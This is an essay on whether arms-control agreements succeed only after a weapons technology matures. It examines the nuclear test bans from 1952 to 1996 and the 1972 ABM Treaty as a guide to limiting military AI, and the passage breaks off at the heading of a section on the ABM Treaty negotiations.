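# Whether arms control succeeds only once a weapons technology matures

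## The claim that limits come only after a technology matures

Arms control is agreement between possible enemies to limit the development, testing, number, deployment or use of weapons. It need not mean disarmament, since two states can each agree to stop at a thousand missiles without scrapping any. Goldberger's *The Future of Arms Control* gives it three aims: to make war less likely, to limit the damage if war comes, and to spend less on armed forces. Agreements can apply at any stage of a weapon's life, from rules against spreading the underlying technology to rules on use in battle. They are uncommon, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that states mostly compete in military technology without limits.

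One common explanation for the exceptions is that rivals limit a weapon only after its technology has stopped changing fast, or after neither side can pull ahead in the contest over it. The usual evidence is the Cold War bans on nuclear tests, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against incoming missiles, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which capped the number of missile launchers. Other writers think that the best moment comes early and passes once armed forces have built their plans around a weapon. The disagreement matters in late 2026 because artificial intelligence (AI) is still improving fast. Governments that want to limit AI must wait if the first view is right, but may be missing their best chance if the second is.

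A technology is mature when its main performance measures have stopped improving much and its military use is clear. An early limit is one that states agree to before deploying the weapon in large numbers or using it in war.

### Three versions of the claim

People who link limits to maturity may mean different things. The strongest version, the precondition claim, is that rivals can agree on limits only after the technology matures. The weaker durability claim is that rivals can agree on limits at any time, but only those signed after maturity last. The opposing early-window claim is that the best chance to set limits comes near the start of a weapon's life.

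The claim that limits come only after a technology matures seems to have no defender in print, at least as a general rule. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers refutes it, because states adopted the ban before any of them had deployed such a weapon. Ford (2021) comes closest to defending the claim in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, a speech to US Air Force planners. Ford, who had recently been the most senior American official for arms control, called military autonomy (weapons that can choose and attack targets without a human operator) "not yet well enough developed or understood" for much effective regulation. He thought this would be an obstacle even if negotiators could define the weapons and trust Russia and China to obey the rules, and he doubted both. But he was speaking only of autonomy, and he could imagine an early treaty on it that reaffirmed the laws of war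 and required every state to review the legality of new weapons.

Limits on weapons have tended to come late. According to Kühn (2019) in *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?*, states took almost a quarter of a century to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and almost fifty years from the first long-range rockets to agree on controls over missile technology. But he finds the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons encouraging because they began before the weapons had become a dangerous feature of world politics, and he does not conclude that states had to wait so long in the earlier cases.

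Scharre and Lamberth come closest to the durability claim. They write that some agreements succeed only until technology or politics changes, then collapse. Their main example is the Hague peace conference of 1899, where delegates correctly foresaw trouble from bombs dropped by balloon and from shells filled with gas, but wrote rules based on mistaken forecasts of how those weapons would develop. Scharre and Lamberth think states are unlikely to predict such details for any new weapon. They recommend writing early bans around a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does by prohibiting lasers intended to blind permanently. On this view, how long an agreement lasts depends at least as much on its wording as on its timing.

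Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) make the plainest recent case for early limits in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They urge willing states to act before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that no state can accept limits on them, and they think the time left may be short. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) also writes of a "window of opportunity" for autonomous weapons, because removing weapons and know-how that have already spread may be much harder than stopping the spread. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than governments and international organisations can design rules.

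These writers follow an older school that studies what it calls preventive arms control. Its members study the possible military uses of new technology and propose limits before anyone deploys the result. Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, finds preventive elements in the nuclear test treaties, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Two of those are also standard evidence for the view that limits come only after a technology matures. Both readings are possible because one treaty can limit both existing and future weapons, so we can't judge much from its date until we know which part of the technology it stopped.

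The argument of Wan and colleagues has a weakness. They find that states built the most durable inspection systems when each adversary stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to find out about it. That describes the late Cold War, when the weapons in question had been in service for decades. The finding is better evidence for the importance of shared danger than of acting early. Peczeli (2024) takes a position between the camps, arguing that states should leave the development of emerging technologies alone and limit their most destabilising uses.

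### A plateau is not a stalemate

The popular account conflates a plateau with a stalemate. A plateau is a period when a technology's performance levels off after improving quickly. A stalemate is a competition in which further effort by either side brings no usable advantage, whether or not the technology is still improving.

A stalemate can arrive while a weapons technology is still improving, and a long-established weapon can still offer an advantage. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, recounts that by the time of the 1963 test ban President Kennedy had realised that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. That was a stalemate in the sense that mattered most, yet the two countries kept improving the accuracy and readiness of their missiles through the 1970s and 1980s. The 1972 SALT agreement froze launchers while those improvements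 were under way. Cruisers, by contrast, were a long-established class of warship in 1927, when the United States and Britain failed to agree on limits for them. By Ford's account, each thought cruisers vital to its far-flung interests and feared what the other might build.

For AI, the difference between a plateau and a stalemate is large. A plateau, if one came, would show up in test results and affect everyone. A stalemate could come while the systems were still improving, if each side matched the other quickly enough.

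The claim also cannot be disproved if observers judge maturity in hindsight, calling a weapon mature if its treaty held and immature if the treaty failed. A fair test would judge maturity from what the signatories could have known when they signed. It would also specify the measure, since a missile's range may have levelled off while its accuracy is still improving. Similarly, if the only evidence of a stalemate is that both sides were willing to sign, the stalemate cannot explain why they signed.

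The timing of arms control agreements may also have causes that have little to do with the weapons. Cameron explains the superpower agreements of 1963 to 1972 largely by politics: fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, fear that many more states would get the bomb, and growing impatience among allies and citizens with the burdens of the Cold War. If that is right, the weapons' maturity may have coincided with the treaties without causing them.

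### What maturity makes easier, and what it makes harder

David Collingridge made an argument about technology in general in 1980 that contains both a case for waiting and a case for acting early. While a technology is young, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time people discover the bad ones, the technology has often become so much a part of the economy and daily life that controlling it is extremely difficult. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) reproduces the passage "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. Winner (1980) similarly argued that a society has the most choice about things like roads, power lines and tomato-harvesting machines when it first introduces them, and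 almost none after the first commitments. Weapons add a complication, because a state deciding whether to give one up must also consider what a rival will choose.

Mature weapons are easier to limit partly because they are easier to define and count. In 1926 and 1927, a League of Nations commission tried to prepare limits on air forces while aircraft were improving rapidly. Its members could not agree on whether to count total engine horsepower, the load the aircraft could lift, or the number of people in the air service, and Ford notes that each government favoured the measure that suited its own air force. They also knew that civil aircraft could be put to military use and that the equipment they listed might soon stop mattering. The talks produced no agreement. Ford blames the pace of technology, but also the number of states involved and how different their situations were, so the episode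 only partly supports the view that aircraft were too new to limit.

Governments can also agree to limits more easily when they know what they are giving up. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a new weapon's military value is uncertain, and that states may hold on to one that seems potentially decisive. Its horrors are also uncertain, and governments did not fully grasp those of poison gas and nuclear weapons until someone had used them.

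Another argument concerns parity, or rough equality of forces. A state with nothing to trade has little bargaining power, and time gives the weaker side a chance to catch up. *Emerging Technologies and Next Generation Arms Control*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that China and Russia now have no incentive to negotiate over new weapons if the United States is not building them too.

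However, a mature weapon is usually already in somebody's arsenal. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) compared attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and found that states have been somewhat willing to limit weapons they have not yet deployed, but that bans on widely deployed weapons face long resistance. Campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, began around 1970, but the treaties banning them came in 1997 and 2008, respectively. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in both weapons, have resisted the bans.

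Scharre and Lamberth explain why weapons become harder to limit once armed forces have them. The forces come to depend on a weapon for their security, and it gains advocates inside the services. Existing stocks also add to the work of verification, in which each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. Under a ban on a weapon that nobody has made, inspectors look for new factories and tests. Once both sides have arsenals, inspectors must also account for every shell or warhead that a government might have kept back.

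Watts sees only a tenuous link between a weapon being undeployed and states being willing to limit it. States seldom develop weapons that plainly violate the laws of war, so some undeployed weapons may be easy to ban only because few governments wanted them. His evidence on new weapons is also mixed. States accepted early limits on aerial bombardment and on chemical and biological weapons, but resisted early efforts to limit submarines, nuclear weapons and, for some years, blinding lasers. Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness probably matters more than any other factor, and Scharre and Lamberth also put military value first. If they are right, a weapon's age matters mainly because states learn over time how useful it is.

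### Why a clear leader refuses and an even match may not

A hypothetical example shows how the balance between rivals can matter more than the state of the technology. Two states are racing to build a weapon. Winning is a gain of 100, and losing is a loss of 150 because the loser must live under threat. If both states keep a ban, each ends up at zero. A state that weighs only these outcomes will accept the ban if its chance of winning times 100 is less than its chance of losing times 150.

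| A state's chance of winning | Chance of winning × 100 | Chance of losing × 150 | Response to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 30 | Refuses |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | Accepts |
| 20% | 20 | 120 | Accepts |

The state with an 80 per cent chance refuses a ban, although its rival, with 20 per cent, would sign. Two states with even odds both sign, and they may do so while the technology is still moving fast. If the laggard closes the gap, so that the leader's chance falls from 80 to 55 per cent, the leader can expect 55 without a ban and 67.5 with one, so a ban it had rejected becomes attractive. This can happen before the technology levels off. Trager argues more generally that arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. Foresight can also lead a state to accept limits before it loses its lead. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*,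 argues that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to think that their lead will be short.

The result depends on the assumption that losing hurts more than winning helps. If winning brought a gain of 100 and losing a loss of 100, the favourite would refuse a ban unless the odds were exactly even. The cost of racing makes a ban easier to accept. If racing costs each side 20 whoever wins, a state will accept a ban when its chance of winning is below 68 per cent, up from 60 per cent without that cost. A likely stalemate strengthens this effect, because neither side then has much chance of winning and the race brings little besides its cost.

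Two evenly matched rivals may fail to agree on a ban simply because neither can see what the other is doing. Leaving out the cost of racing, a race at even odds is worth −25 to each state on average. If a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will secretly break the ban and win, signing is worth −15, which is still better than racing. At 30 per cent, signing is worth −45, and the state refuses. Signing becomes worse than racing when the chance rises above about 17 per cent.

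History does not always match this calculation. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union, which was behind, rejected the plan because, in Trager's account, it would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The calculation assumes that a ban leaves both sides level, but a real proposal may not.

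### Five questions for each case

A fair test of the three claims requires asking the same questions about every agreement and answering them, as far as possible, from what people knew at the time.

1. How far had the technology come when the parties signed? The answer needs a named measure of performance, and it needs to separate a plateau from a stalemate.
2. Who was ahead, and did the leader expect to stay there?
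3. What exactly did the agreement limit, and could the other side see a breach? A cap on large objects in the open is easier to check than a limit on research.
4. What did each side give up? A ban on a weapon that nobody wanted says little about whether rivals can restrain one that they do want.
5. How long did the limit hold, and where did the competition go? Rivals may keep an agreement faithfully and move their money and engineers to whatever it left open.

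## Nuclear test bans, 1952 to 1996

The first proposals for a nuclear test ban aimed to stop a weapon that did not yet exist. In September 1949 the United States announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, and a secret debate began in Washington over whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to build. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel.

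Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, physicists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the United States should forgo the hydrogen bomb if other countries pledged to do the same. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect another country's work once it reached a test. No one had presented this proposal to President Truman when he ordered work on the bomb to go ahead in January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, gave an account of these events in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman was right to reject a one-sided American halt, but that his advisers should also have offered him a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests.

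### The 1952 proposal to hold off the first hydrogen bomb

The idea came up again in 1952 among five disarmament consultants whom Secretary of State Dean Acheson had appointed. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War. Bundy was their secretary. According to the *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), they decided to ask first whether serious disarmament work could help American security at all, and Oppenheimer thought the answer might well be no.

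Later that month they agreed that the United States should postpone its first hydrogen bomb test, due on 1 November, and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one.

The consultants argued that a test ban would block the hydrogen bomb without requiring inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. No government could rely on a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and the explosion would throw so much radioactive debris into the atmosphere that a rival could detect it from outside the country. The consultants also argued that an American test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible. The United States and its allies had more large cities to lose than the Soviet Union did, and their lead in atomic bombs was big enough that they could safely wait.

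Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that outside monitoring would always be good enough, and he hoped that an American lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten Moscow into disarming. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later examined the risk of a Soviet breakout by comparing the two countries' tests. He concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear explosion and still had time to match it, with a much larger stock of atomic bombs to protect it meanwhile. Bundy found this convincing as a technical argument, but he thought no president could have survived politically the appearance of a Soviet breakthrough after an American decision to hold back.

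*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that the consultants had no support in Washington, where Acheson and the military leaders wanted the power they expected the bomb to bring. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, also urged a postponement in a September letter to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which the nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2012) has published. In October Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the panel's proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, and the test went ahead on schedule. The Soviet Union exploded a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

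The episode fits the expectation that a clear leader will refuse a ban. It is weak evidence of whether the two rivals could have agreed, because no American official ever asked the Soviet government. Even Bundy, who had worked for the consultants and was hardly neutral, did not claim that Stalin would have accepted. But the proposal shows that a limit can be easy to verify while the technology is still immature. A first test was large, visible from abroad and necessary to develop the weapon, which would be much harder to stop afterward.

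### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons) and covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive fallout. One of them died. President Eisenhower, worried that the world thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", considered proposing a pause in testing. His defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Lewis Strauss, who now ran the Atomic Energy Commission, all opposed it, and in June he dropped the idea. That November his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, talked the French prime minister out of proposing a moratorium at the United Nations.

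In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put Washington under pressure to respond. Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) uses declassified American documents to describe what followed. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first sent scientists to Geneva to work out whether they could monitor a ban.

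The scientists had four main methods. Aircraft and ground stations could filter radioactive dust from the air, which proved that an explosion was nuclear and could reveal something about the bomb's design. Other instruments recorded the pressure wave that a large blast sends through the atmosphere, or its burst of radio energy. The debris from underground tests stays in the rock, so the main evidence for them was ground vibrations, which earthquakes also cause. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others, but recordings of a small event from a few distant stations may not show the difference.

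The experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified sending inspectors. An American government study, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, proposed a more intrusive system with fewer stations. It called for about 70 in the Soviet Union and China, mobile teams free to go at once to any suspected test site, and rights to fly over parts of both countries.

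The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. Negotiations on a permanent ban began in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three governments rushed through more tests in the weeks beforehand. The talks then stalled over inspection. The Soviet side at first wanted monitoring posts staffed mainly by the host country and a veto over inspection visits. New data, which turned out to be misleading, convinced American officials that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Critics of the moratorium also worked out ways to cheat, such as exploding a bomb in a large cavity to muffle its vibrations. In early 1960 the negotiators came close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests, but that May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the coming summit fell apart.

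In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported to Kennedy on whether the United States needed to resume testing. In its *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, released by the Office of the Historian with some deletions, the panel could not tell whether the Soviet Union had been testing secretly. If neither side tested, it expected the United States to keep some technical superiority for a while. If only the Soviet Union tested, secretly and on a large scale, it might pull ahead in three or four years. No one on the panel thought any American test was too urgent for a reasonable delay. The White House therefore planned what Bundy (1961), in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, called "one last try" in Geneva, with the American negotiator returning around 20 August.

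The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. The moratorium had lasted almost three years without a treaty or any inspection, and it collapsed when one government decided that testing was worth the criticism. As Kennedy prepared to resume tests in the atmosphere, Time magazine reported that American officials had concluded that the new Soviet tests had produced fission triggers for hydrogen bombs that were better than American triggers.

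The pause also did little to reduce the total number of tests. The United States tested 77 times in 1958, not at all in 1959 and 1960, 10 times in 1961 and 96 times in 1962. That is an average of nearly 37 a year, compared with 32 in 1957, the last full year before the pause. The Soviet average over the same period was about 34, up from 16 in 1957.

### How close warheads were to their limit

The best single measure of a strategic warhead's performance is its yield-to-weight ratio, the explosive energy it releases per kilogram. A higher ratio allows a smaller missile to deliver the same explosion, or leaves room for decoys. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, put the practical limit at about 6 kilotons per kilogram. Public estimates for some American weapons show that designers approached this limit quickly.

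| Weapon | Year | Yield (kilotons) | Weight (kilograms) | Kilotons per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima bomb | 1945 | 15 | 4,400 | 0.003 |
| First hydrogen device | 1952 | 10,400 | 74,000 | 0.14 |
| Bravo | 1954 | 15,000 | 10,700 | 1.4 |
| Mark 41 bomb | about 1960 | 25,000 | 4,800 | 5.2 |
| W56 missile warhead | 1963 | 1,200 | 270 | 4.4 |
| W88 missile warhead | late 1980s | 475 | 360 | 1.3 |

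The yield-to-weight ratio rose about 1,500-fold between 1945 and the Mark 41, which left room for a further gain of perhaps 15 per cent. By this measure the technology had plateaued before the 1963 treaty. The W88's ratio is lower because the fission trigger takes up a larger share of a small warhead, and because by the 1980s designers cared more about a narrow shape that would keep the warhead accurate.

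The Panofsky panel foresaw the plateau in strategic warheads. It thought surprises in their yield-to-weight ratio were "very unlikely" beyond the gains it already predicted. But it saw plenty of room for invention in tactical weapons, the smaller ones for use on a battlefield, including designs that would use less nuclear material, fit inside ordinary shells or release more neutrons. It also warned that unknown effects of nuclear explosions might still matter for missile defence. A test ban would therefore have stopped little progress in the yield-to-weight ratio of strategic warheads but a good deal in tactical weapons.

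### The 1963 treaty

Negotiators spent the early 1960s arguing over how many inspections a year would deter cheating. The United States first asked for 20, then 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet Union usually offered 3, but offered none in late 1961 and 2 or 3 again at the end of 1962. The gap looks small, but Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

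The three governments solved the problem by exempting underground tests, which needed inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions only in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each side could monitor the other for these explosions from a distance. In the March 1961 *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, the physicist James Fisk told Kennedy's disarmament adviser that American instruments had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of detecting an underwater explosion as small as 0.2 to 0.4 kilotons near the Soviet Union or China.

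The treaty did little to limit weapons designers. Panofsky's panel had already found that testing only underground would not seriously impair the development of new warheads, though it would make some tests harder and more expensive. The main loss was the chance to study high-altitude explosions, which the panel thought interesting for missile defence but not critical. The Joint Chiefs supported ratification only after Kennedy had accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring.

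The timing suggests that the plateau in yield-to-weight ratios mattered less than politics in making the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty possible. The United States had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. The yield-to-weight ratio hardly changed between his last refusal and his acceptance. In that time, the Cuban missile crisis occurred, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech, and the quarrel worsened between Moscow and Beijing, whose bomb programme Kennedy hoped a treaty would help to isolate. One technical change does fit Khrushchev's reversal, as the Soviet Union had just finished 138 tests in two years and may have felt able to stop testing in the open.

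The Joint Chiefs' position also counts against the claim that states sign once they have nothing left to learn. In April 1963 the Chiefs still argued that only energetic testing in every environment would give the United States superiority. If both sides had thought warhead design was complete, they would have had much less reason to insist on keeping underground tests.

### Test counts before and after 1963

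The usual public tallies include every nuclear explosion that governments have acknowledged or others have detected, and some count several simultaneous blasts as one test.

| Country | Tests through 1963 | Tests from 1964 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 715 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 45 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 210 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 45 |

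India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all began testing later, add another 11. The American rate rose after the treaty, from about 24 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to about 45 between 1964 and 1970. The Soviet rate rose from about 10 to about 16 over the same periods, although the later figure includes some explosions for mining and civil engineering. *Arms Control in the Cold War*, a lecture from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, gives 54 per cent as the share of American tests between 1945 and 1980 that took place after 1963. The tallies above give 60 per cent, probably because they include tests that the United States kept secret until 1993.

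Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers to develop nuclear arms by making underground testing routine. The test counts are consistent with that, but they do not show how many tests there would have been without a treaty. The arms race of the 1960s might have pushed the number even higher. The treaty did end fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, and none of the three has tested above ground since. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. The treaty has worked as a public health measure for more than sixty years, but it failed almost immediately to slow the development of warheads.

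### The 150-kiloton limit of 1974

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect only at the end of March 1976, which gave both sides 21 months to finish larger tests.

The plateau and the treaty fit together well here, because very high yields had become less useful and each side could do without them. Flight tests, which the treaty did not restrict, were making missiles more accurate, and a warhead that lands closer to its target needs less power to destroy it. Both countries were also putting several smaller warheads on each missile. Designers could still test a large weapon's fission trigger at full strength and its thermonuclear stage at a reduced yield, then calculate the rest. The United States built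 the 475-kiloton W88 this way, without testing it at full power.

The number of tests shows no slowdown either. The Soviet Union tested 21 times in 1974 and 31 times in both 1978 and 1979.

Verification proved harder than the negotiators had hoped. Seismologists estimate a test's yield from the strength of its vibrations, which rises by roughly 0.75 units of magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield. The old, rigid rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries vibrations better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion there looks about a third of a unit stronger than an identical American one. Without a correction, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would look like one of more than 400 kilotons in Nevada. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations through much of the 1980s, while many seismologists thought the Soviets were keeping to the limit.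 In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site with cables buried close to the bomb, which helped to settle how they would check yields. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

Both governments had promised to observe the limit in the meantime, so the unratified agreement held through the worst years of late Cold War hostility. That supports the view that limits on a mature capability last. But in 1982 Bundy credited the treaty with accepting the principle of inspection and called it "otherwise unimportant", and a limit that restricts little is easy to keep.

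### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992. The Cold War had ended, and the US Congress had voted for a halt in testing. Negotiations on a worldwide ban began in 1994. France and China kept testing during the talks, and China carried out its last test eight weeks before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. All five established nuclear powers signed it.

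They could do so partly because they had found another way to look after their weapons. The American programme, called stockpile stewardship, began in the mid-1990s. It relies on several kinds of experiment that stop short of a nuclear explosion:

- Technicians take warheads apart and check whether the plutonium, explosives and other parts are ageing.
- In subcritical tests, scientists squeeze plutonium with explosives but use too little of it to sustain a chain reaction.
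- X-ray machines photograph model triggers as they collapse inwards.
- Lasers at Livermore heat and compress tiny fuel pellets until they fuse, which lets scientists study conditions similar to those inside a hydrogen bomb.

Supercomputers then simulate a whole explosion, and scientists check the programs against records from the 1,030 American tests.

This changed what each signatory gave up. The United States could no longer prove a radically new design, but it kept a large archive of test data, the fastest computers and a stock of warheads that it had already tested. China signed after 45 tests, with much less data. India refused to sign, objecting among other things that the ban let the existing nuclear powers improve their arsenals in the laboratory. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

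Of the three treaties, the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty most strongly supports the claim that limits follow maturity. States with decades of testing behind them accepted the ban, and those still developing their first weapons stayed out. But maturity doesn't explain the whole pattern. American strategic warheads had been near their yield-to-weight limit for more than thirty years, yet underground testing continued until the Cold War ended. China signed even though it had tested far less than the United States or the Soviet Union.

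Detection had also improved. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, along with networks that detect sound in the air and oceans and collect radioactive particles and gases. This system picked up North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. Opponents in the US Senate argued in 1999 that a country could still hide very small explosions and that stewardship might fail to keep the stockpile reliable. The Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48.

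### Where the ban stands

The treaty is still not in force in late 2026. To take effect, it must be ratified by all 44 countries on a list of states that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Until the treaty enters into force, no member can demand an on-site inspection, although the monitoring stations already operate.

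On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the American military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he said were already testing. Days earlier, Russia had announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but these tested the vehicles and involved no nuclear explosions. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any warhead test, said within days that the planned work would involve no nuclear explosion either. On 5 November the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told his officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations to test.

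In February 2026 a senior American arms control official accused China of carrying out a small, secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 and muffling its vibrations. China denied it. The head of the organisation that runs the monitoring network said its stations had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on that date, but added that they could not be sure of detecting a test below about half a kiloton.

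## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up almost all defences based on ABMs, interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles or warheads. ABM technology was still improving quickly, unlike strategic warheads in 1963, and senior American officials expected the United States to lead the world in it.

### How missile defence worked around 1970

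The American system, Safeguard, used a very large radar near the Canadian border to detect Soviet warheads coming over the Arctic. Another radar, close to the interceptors, would track the warheads and guide the interceptors towards them. The long-range interceptor, Spartan, carried a warhead of about five megatons that exploded above the atmosphere, where its X-rays could disable an incoming warhead miles away. A smaller interceptor, Sprint, would attack whatever got past Spartan. It reached about ten times the speed of sound in some five seconds and exploded inside the atmosphere. Both needed nuclear warheads because no guidance system of the time could reliably steer one object into another at a combined speed of several miles a second. The Soviet Union was building a simpler system around Moscow, also with nuclear-armed interceptors.

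The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained the weaknesses of these defences in "Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems", a Scientific American article of March 1968. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead and can look the same on radar. An attacker could also scatter thin wires that reflect radar waves, jam the radars, or explode a warhead high up to create a cloud of charged particles that blocks radar. The defender's own interceptors could black out the radars in the same way.

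Once light decoys enter the atmosphere, air resistance slows them more than the warhead, so the defense can tell them apart. But by then the warhead is only seconds from its target, and an interceptor launched that late can protect only a small area.

### The cost of adding a warhead and the cost of stopping it

A calculation with invented prices shows how these problems favour the attacker. Suppose a warhead and an interceptor each cost one unit, including their share of the missiles and radars, and an interceptor destroys its target 70 per cent of the time. Two interceptors fired at one warhead will both miss 9 per cent of the time, so a defender that accepts that risk needs two interceptors for each new warhead. Suppose also that a light decoy costs 0.02 units and that the short-range interceptors have to guard 25 cities.

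| What the attacker adds | What the defender must add | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Defender's cost per unit spent by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | 2 long-range interceptors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One warhead and nine decoys | 20 long-range interceptors | 1.18 | 20 | 17 |
| One warhead that could go to any of 25 cities | 2 short-range interceptors at each city | 1 | 50 | 50 |

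Long-range interceptors can cover many cities but cannot distinguish warheads from decoys. Short-range interceptors avoid the decoy problem, but the defender must place them at every city because the attacker chooses which one to strike. To break even with short-range interceptors, the defender would need each one to cost a fiftieth as much as a warhead.

An imperfect missile defence can protect missile silos even if it cannot protect cities. If 90 of an attacker's 1,000 warheads get through, they will destroy much of a country when aimed at its cities, but when aimed at 1,000 silos they will leave more than 900 missiles able to retaliate. Time's *The ABM* reported that Bethe, testifying to a Senate subcommittee, called the American components "well designed" and accepted the use of Sprint interceptors to protect silos. He objected to relying on Spartan interceptors in space, where decoys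 work best.

Safeguard was poorly suited even to protecting silos, because its few large radars were easy targets. In January 1971 two of President Nixon's staff estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence. The estimate appears in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Burr's (2001) annotated collection of declassified papers.

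Some engineers still wanted to build a defence. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) told the Pentagon that one appeared to be needed, since the Soviet Union was already deploying interceptors. But the report also noted that the United States was responding to the Soviet system by rushing decoys and similar devices into service, as Garwin and Bethe expected any attacker to do.

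### From Glassboro to Moscow

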